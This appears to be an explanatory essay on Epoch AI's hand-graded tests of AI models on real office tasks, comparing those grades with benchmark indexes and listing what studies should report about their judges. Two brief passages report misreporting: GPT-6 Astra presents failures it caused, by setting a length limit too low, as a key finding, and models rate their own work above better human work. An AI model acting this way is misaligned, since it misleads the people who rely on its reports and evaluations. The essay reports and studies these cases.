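Benchmarks usually contain tasks that a computer can grade easily, but much office work is hard to grade automatically. In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff graded six models by hand on tasks from their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard expected of an employee on any task.

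Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable's score as 174, a record at the time. But when staff graded the work by hand, Fable averaged about 82 percent and Astra 65 percent. Someone choosing a model for this kind of work from the index alone would have missed that difference.

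Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round of such grading, in October, had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. The older models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65 percent, although Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 166.

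Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the outputs satisfied 65 percent of the rubric items, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of them if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who had never run such an experiment might well have believed it. The example also shows why averaging rubric items can mislead, since a report can satisfy most of them and still have a worthless main conclusion.

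The November round used a high standard, and a different standard changed the result. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but not an employee's. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a company that let them grade themselves would have got a much more flattering result.

Epoch's finding that no model passed any task is less striking because Epoch removes tasks that AI can already do. It dropped a basic charting task from the October evaluation after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Staff may also grade strictly when judging whether a machine could replace them. It would help to have them grade their colleagues' work on the same rubric, without knowing who made it, to see how strict they are. Human work doesn't always pass review either, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the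 changes written by humans. If Epoch's staff gave a colleague's finished work 90 percent, Fable's 82 percent would be much closer to human performance than it appears.

### What a study should report about its judges

- The question the evaluation is meant to answer, and why these judges can answer it.
- The criterion for expertise, how the researchers checked it, and how the judges did on any items with known answers.
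- How familiar the judges were with AI output, and whether they knew or guessed who had made each work.
- How many works each judge saw, how many judges saw each work, and how much time and pay they had.
- Results for each group of judges separately, with individual choices as well as any majority or adjudicated verdicts.
- How often judges agreed with each other, and with themselves when they saw the same work again.
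- How the same judges rated comparable human work.
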